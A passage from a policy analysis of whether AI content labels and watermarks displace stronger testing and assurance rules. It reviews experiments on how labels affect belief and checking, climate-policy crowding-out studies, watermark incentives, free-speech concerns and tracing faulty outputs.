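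The British result is the most reliable, because the institute has a large budget and works almost entirely on assurance. Assurance is probably ahead at NIST and the AI Office too, since a large share of the mixed work would have to concern provenance to change the result. The answer is less certain for the US government as a whole. DARPA's earlier spending on detecting fakes could exceed several years of the testing centre's budget, but its spending on robust AI could put assurance ahead again.

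These totals cannot show whether one side took resources from the other, because a government that spends more on testing than on labels may still have cut testing to pay for labels.

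## Experiments and arguments on whether labels displace stronger checks

Unlike totals of money, staff and laws, experiments can show what would have happened without labels. Several teams have run randomised experiments on how AI labels affect readers. Nobody appears to have tested whether a labelling law weakens support for a testing law, so the closest evidence comes from climate policy.

### What an AI label does to belief

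Four large experiments had people judge the same items with and without an AI label. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) showed people in the United States and Britain a mix of true and false headlines, some written by humans and some by ChatGPT. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) showed each participant one image, which journalists or fact-checkers had found to be both AI-generated and misleading. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) gave a representative sample of British adults an article about a universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. Half of them saw a line at the end attributing the article to ChatGPT.

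In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested whether labeling AI images has side effects. Participants saw 24 social media posts, six for each combination of a true or false claim with an AI or human-made image. One group saw no labels, and another saw a label on every AI image. In a third group, one in three posts had the wrong label or wrongly lacked one.

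| Experiment | Participants | Belief in labelled items | Belief in unlabelled items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | About 2,000 Americans | Accuracy rating fell by 0.21 on a scale from 1 to 6 | No significant change |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | 3,223 Americans | Fell by 0.14 standard deviations with the label "AI-Generated" | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 British adults | Accuracy rating fell by 0.16 on a 5-point scale | Not tested |
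| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 people in the EU and the US | Readers rejected 84.9% of false claims with a labelled AI image, and 82.1% without the label | Rose for false claims with human-made images |

The label lowered belief slightly in every experiment, by about 4% of the range on both rating scales. Participants in the headline experiment marked down true and false headlines about equally, so the label didn't help them tell the two apart. They could already do that fairly well without labels, rating true headlines 1.32 points above false ones, a gap six times as large as the label's effect.

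Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured this ability directly, with a score called *d′*:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*).

Here *H* is the share of true claims that a reader believes, *F* is the share of false claims they believe, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A reader who believes equal shares of true and false claims scores 0. The average was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. Given participants' general tendency towards disbelief, a reader who scores 0.47 believes about 41% of true claims and 24% of false ones, while a reader who scores 0.41 believes about 40% and 25%. The labels helped people reject false claims with AI images, but also made them doubt true claims with such images.

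Readers seem to penalise the label because they overestimate what AI did. In a second experiment with about 3,000 people, Altay and Gilardi told some participants that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had polished it, and told others that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. The penalty disappeared in both groups. It remained among people who were given no explanation and those who were told that AI had chosen the topic and written everything.

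Unfamiliarity with generative AI may also contribute to the penalty. Among the British participants, first reading a short explanation of the technology reduced the penalty by 0.16 points. Only 7% of people in Britain used ChatGPT weekly in mid-2024, when Wang and colleagues ran their survey, so a repeat today might well find a smaller effect.

People can also doubt a text and still be persuaded by it. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages were about equally persuasive whether participants thought an AI model had written them, thought a human expert had, or had no information about the author. The British readers' support for a basic income did not change with the label either. *From AI labels to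 trust* reports that labels made AI videos seem less authentic but had no direct effect on trust or on willingness to share them.

### Whether unlabelled items gain undeserved trust

When a site uses fact-checks to mark some false stories as false, readers can become more inclined to believe the false stories it has missed. Psychologists call this the *implied truth effect*, and AI labels might produce it too.

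The evidence is divided on whether labelling some content affects how people judge the rest. Altay and Gilardi labelled only half of ChatGPT's headlines for one group and found no significant change in how people rated the unlabelled ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that people who saw labels on some posts were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. The images may explain the difference, since readers tend to treat pictures as evidence that something happened. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), a study of how social media platforms label content under EU law, cites several newer experiments that also raise doubts about labels, including some that found greater belief in unlabelled, misleading AI content.

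Even a small effect of this kind could outweigh the benefit of labels, because much false content doesn't involve AI. Suppose 300 of 1,000 false posts have AI images and 700 have human-made ones, like the picture of the bank queue with a false caption. If labels cut belief in the first group by 2.8 percentage points, as in the table, the average reader will believe about 8 fewer false posts. A rise of only 1.2 points in belief in the other 700 would cancel that gain.

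The effect would also reward people who remove labels. A fabricated picture stripped of its metadata avoids the loss of credibility that a label causes, and may gain some credibility from appearing next to labelled pictures.

### Whether labels make readers check less

Few experiments have measured how much readers check posts, and their results conflict. Measuring belief is not a substitute, because a reader can believe a post less without checking it less.

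Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants how likely they were to look for more information about the post. The plain "AI-Generated" label barely changed their answers (−0.03 and −0.02 standard deviations in the two experiments). A label stating that someone had edited or digitally altered the image lowered the reported likelihood by 0.17 standard deviations. This reduction may be harmless, because all these images were misleading and a reader who has dismissed one has less reason to look it up. The same reduction would be harmful for a genuine photograph with slightly corrected colours.

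Among the British readers, interest in learning more about a basic income fell by about 0.1 on a four-point scale. This too is only indirect evidence about checking, since someone can verify a claim in an article without wanting to learn more about the subject.

The most direct evidence, from *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), suggests that labels can increase checking. Readers of news articles checked sources more often when the article disclosed the use of AI, whether in one line or in detail. In interviews, participants said they checked mainly out of curiosity. The one-line notice had little effect on trust or subscriptions, but the detailed one lowered both. A publisher who wants readers to check sources and keep subscribing would therefore choose the short notice. However, the participants were reading news attentively, and someone scrolling past a video may not be curious enough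 to check its source.

Participants who saw labels in the experiment with 24 posts used them as a shortcut rather than thinking harder about accuracy in general, and they kept doing so when a third of the labels were wrong. Thinking harder should have improved their judgments of every kind of post, including those with human-made images. It did not happen for every kind, and participants were no more or less confident in their answers.

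An assurance label may carry a greater risk of this kind. *Verified, not generated* (2026) examines AI-written study materials at a university that were labelled as checked by an expert. Students relied on the label instead of checking the materials carefully themselves. This was reasonable while the expert's checks were thorough, because the students knew the expert as a tutor. But the label could stay in place after the checks became hasty, for instance if the amount of AI material grew faster than the tutor's hours. An "AI-generated" notice gives readers no comparable reason to check less carefully, since it does not imply that anyone has checked the material.

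The suggested remedy is a record of who checked what, and when. This is provenance information about the check, and it would let a student see that the tutor last checked a chapter before the course changed.

These experiments therefore offer little support for the idea that plain AI labels make readers check less. They are weaker evidence about the long run, because most of them tested people in one sitting. *When news is "written by artificial intelligence"*, a systematic review of research on journalism, found ten studies of disclosure notices, but few of them made it possible to separate the effect of the notice from that of the stated author. A six-month field experiment on a social media platform, counting how often people opened a source, would be much better evidence.

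### Whether a mild policy weakens support for a strong one

Crowding out could also happen among voters and legislators, who may feel that a labelling law has dealt with the problem. Six experiments published in 2019 tested this idea on two American climate policies. The strong policy was a carbon tax of $40 per ton. The mild one was a *nudge*, a measure that steers people without forbidding anything. Electricity companies would enrol households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

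In the first three experiments, participants imagined they were policymakers. Some could only accept or reject the tax, while others could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither. The last three experiments mainly compared people who decided on the tax first with people who decided on the nudge first.

| Experiment | Participants compared | Support for the tax, alone or first | Support for the tax, with the nudge or after it |
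|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| 2, ordinary description of the tax | 401 | 72% | 63% |
| 2, higher living costs spelled out | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| 3, renewable energy nudge | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| 3, retirement savings nudge | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| 4 | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| 5, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| 6 | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The nudge lowered support for the tax each time both addressed the same problem. A nudge on retirement savings did not, so participants were not just reluctant to pass two policies at once. The fourth experiment found the same pattern outside climate policy. Support for expanding Social Security fell from 59% to 41% when people considered a savings nudge first. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

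The fifth experiment matters most for legislation, because more than half of the graduates had held a job in which they influenced public policy. They showed the effect despite their training and experience. But all the decisions were hypothetical, and nobody lobbied the participants or negotiated with them.

Three of the drops in the table, both in the second experiment and the one in the sixth, were not statistically significant. Those samples were rather small for the purpose. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, researchers need about

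(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 353

people in each group, and these comparisons had about 200. Taken together, the climate experiments still show a clear effect.

Two pieces of information removed the nudge's negative effect on support for the tax. In the sixth experiment, before deciding, some participants learned that the nudge would cut emissions only slightly, and 72% of them supported the tax. Others learned that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes, and 73% supported it. Neither message significantly reduced support for the nudge.

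Researchers disagree about how far this generalises. *The i-frame and the s-frame*, which shares an author with the climate experiments, argues that measures aimed at individuals have had disappointingly modest results and drawn support away from changes to the system, and that corporate opponents of regulation have long promoted them for this reason. Its authors include themselves among the researchers who made the mistake of favouring such measures. Others reply that the two kinds of measure can work together and that an individual measure can increase demand for larger reforms. In research on environmental behaviour, one action appears more likely to encourage another when the two are similar, or when people hear why the first one matters.

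### How far the climate results apply to AI

Labels resemble the nudge because they are cheap, they leave the decision to the reader, and people like them. In the survey with 24 posts, 76% of those who had seen labels wanted them on real platforms. Compulsory testing resembles the tax because it costs more and attracts more opposition.

The retirement nudge, however, did not weaken support for the carbon tax, because nobody thought that pensions would reduce emissions. This suggests that an AI label should weaken support for testing only where people believe that both solve the same problem. A voter might well think that a label on a fabricated picture makes a fact-check unnecessary, but probably wouldn't think that a label on a rejection letter fixes a biased hiring tool.

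The two strong policies also differ in who pays. A carbon tax raises the participant's own bills, which gives people a motive to hope that a nudge will be enough. Companies would pay most of the cost of AI testing, at least at first, so the public has less reason to hope that labels will be enough. Companies have more reason to hope this, but a survey of voters would not measure it.

Existing experiments on labels give only a hint about political support, because seeing one label is different from learning that the law requires labels everywhere. Seeing a label changed the British readers' concern about online misinformation by only 0.01 points on a five-point scale, which suggests that it did not reassure them that the problem was under control. Altay and Gilardi likewise found no change in support for labelling.

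Researchers could easily test this directly by asking one group about a law requiring independent audits of AI, and another about the same law with a labelling law also on offer. They could do this for news images, where the two laws seem to address similar problems, and for hiring tools, where they don't. For each use, a third group could first read that a label does not show whether content is accurate, then consider both laws. If the climate results carry over, offering the labelling law should reduce support for audits mainly for news images, and support should recover in the group that read the warning. With 353 people in each of the six groups, the survey would need about 2,100 participants, fewer than Wang and colleagues had.

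### Watermarks as symbolic compliance

The written arguments about priority mostly predate such evidence. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025) warn in their position paper *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* that watermarking could become "a symbolic substitute for the more demanding components of effective AI regulation". They base this claim of crowding out on companies' incentives.

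A company earns goodwill by announcing a watermark, whether or not the mark works. It has less incentive to build a strong one that outsiders can test. A public detector helps people evade detection, because they can alter a text until the detector no longer finds the mark. A restricted detector needs secure systems to manage keys and access. A company that adopts strong marks early may also lose users to rivals that haven't. Without enforceable standards, the easiest sensible choice is to release a weak watermark and publicise it.

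Nemecek and colleagues support this with a small trial, in which a detector recognised four of five watermarked texts but none of another model's ten paraphrases and summaries of them. They also criticise reliance on voluntary commitments. This criticism is somewhat weaker now that the EU and California impose binding duties, although neither sets a minimum detection rate.

The evidence supports the argument's first claim, that companies have reasons to make weak watermarks, but not its second, that governments or companies then do less testing of accuracy and safety. If watermarks were replacing such testing, companies would cite them when asking for relief from it, and regulators would accept them in its place. Neither happened when companies asked the EU for a pause in 2025, and in Illinois OpenAI and Anthropic supported compulsory audits.

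Assurance rules can be symbolic too. A model card that has no specific information about errors costs as little as a weak watermark and reassures buyers just as well. The argument therefore supports verifying compliance with both kinds of rule but doesn't favor either.

Nemecek and colleagues propose strengthening watermarking with shared benchmarks, independent audits and penalties. They acknowledge that this would burden small firms and open-source developers. It would also require engineers who can test AI systems. If these engineers are scarce, competition for them is more likely under serious enforcement of watermarks than under symbolic enforcement.

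### Harm instead of origin

Another criticism is that regulators should target harmful content whatever its origin, since much AI content is harmless and people can lie without AI. The label experiments partly support this. A "False" label lowered ratings of headlines about three times as much as an AI label did. For images, a "Manipulated" label reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, compared with 0.14 for "AI-Generated". Altay and Gilardi conclude that platforms should label false AI content as false, not only as AI-generated.

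The best reply is that AI labels take less work to apply. Somebody has to establish that a claim is false before labelling it, whereas software can label AI output as soon as it is generated. Altay and Gilardi estimate that a "False" label lowers belief in a headline by an average of 9.33 percentage points, and an AI label by 2.66. Fact-checkers would therefore have to label about 29% (2.66/9.33) of false AI headlines to reduce belief in them as much as an AI label on every one, which is a lot of checking for a large platform. But AI labels would also lower belief in true headlines that AI wrote, which accurate "False" labels would not do.

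If this criticism is right, users would believe more falsehoods after a platform moved staff from fact-checking to AI labelling. No study seems to have tested this. The two approaches can also coexist, as the EU's marking duty and its ban on tools for intimate deepfakes do. Choosing between them is necessary only when the same staff have to do both.

### One question about origin, many about correctness

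Defenders of provenance rules can reply that it is easier to start with origin. Whether AI made a picture is the same question for a newspaper and an advertising agency, and one metadata standard can serve both. Standards for correctness differ by field. Doctors don't judge a diagnosis the way courts judge a citation, and employers may disagree about which applicants are qualified.

This suggests that labelling rules would arrive first even where they do not displace testing. The EU fits this pattern, since it finished its marking code while the standards for high-risk systems were still late. China fits less well. Its technical document on content tests came out a year before its labelling measures, but there a single committee could decide which answers were unacceptable without first getting doctors, employers and civil society to agree.

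By the same reasoning, assurance should come early in fields that already have an agreed test. Mathematics is the clearest case, since the volunteers who maintain Lean certified Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis one day after its release in November 2026. Other fields can use general methods, such as held-out test data and error rates, even if each has to write its own questions. A regulator could start with a few of these fields without waiting for a standard that covers everything.

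An article's origin can also be mixed. AI may translate, shorten or illustrate what a person wrote, and readers react differently to each use. That is why the penalty in the headline experiment vanished when AI had only polished the text. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research by Li and Lu in which the publisher's reasons also mattered. People responded better to AI-generated news images when the publisher said it wanted to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money. A short label leaves out both how AI was used and why. The EU code's drafters dropped their finer categories of AI content. This simplified the rule but left readers with less information.

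### Officials as judges of truth

Provenance rules also appeal to people who worry about free speech, because an official who enforces a label only has to know how a text was made. If officials had to enforce accuracy, they might have to decide whether the text is true, and could use that power against critics. China's content test shows this danger, since a model can lose marks for accurate statements that harm the national image.

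Most assurance rules give officials much less power than that. Testing whether a hiring tool finds 70% of qualified applicants, or whether a chatbot gives the correct notice period in a lease, doesn't threaten anyone's freedom of speech. The danger is greatest where the right answer is politically disputed, and a legislature can leave such questions out of a test.

Provenance rules also pose risks to speakers. A visible label makes people say something they might not have chosen to, and a unique number in a file's metadata can help a government find whoever made it. A satirist in an authoritarian country might fear being traced this way more than having to pass an accuracy test.

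If concern for free speech explained why labels come first, governments would avoid judging chatbots' answers but still test narrower systems. The EU roughly fits this pattern, since it imposes an accuracy duty on hiring tools but not on ordinary chatbots. US federal purchasing does not, because OMB requires general-purpose chatbots to answer truthfully. Concern for free speech is a good reason to choose test questions carefully, but it gives little reason to postpone tests whose answers nobody disputes.

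### Tracing faults to a system

Provenance might also help assurance directly, by connecting a faulty output to the system that made it. California's hidden disclosures identify the provider, the system and its version. If a picture guide to mushrooms shows a poisonous species as edible, an investigator can use the disclosure to find out which version of the image generator produced the image, ask the provider to repeat the request, and look for the same mistake in other guides.

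However, someone has to notice the mistake before tracing it, and the mark does not help with that. Many faulty outputs also carry no useful mark. A hiring tool's score has none, and a chatbot's reply may be too short for a reliable watermark. Even if the reply is marked, the person who asked for it usually knows which chatbot wrote it. Tracing is most valuable for content that has travelled far from its source, but that content is also the most likely to have lost its metadata.

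Counts of traced faults can also mislead, unless someone knows how many outputs each system produced. Suppose a tenants' charity traces 40 wrong answers about notice periods to one chatbot and 10 to another. If the first answered 20,000 questions on the subject and the second answered 1,000, the second is five times as likely to be wrong (1% against 0.2%), even though it made fewer errors.

If provenance helps assurance in this way, we should expect investigators to use marks to find faulty systems, and companies to correct faults sooner where marks are compulsory. Researchers could check this from incident reports if the reports recorded how the investigator identified the system. Asking the charity's two chatbots the same 500 questions would give a fairer comparison than the complaints do, and would not require a watermark.
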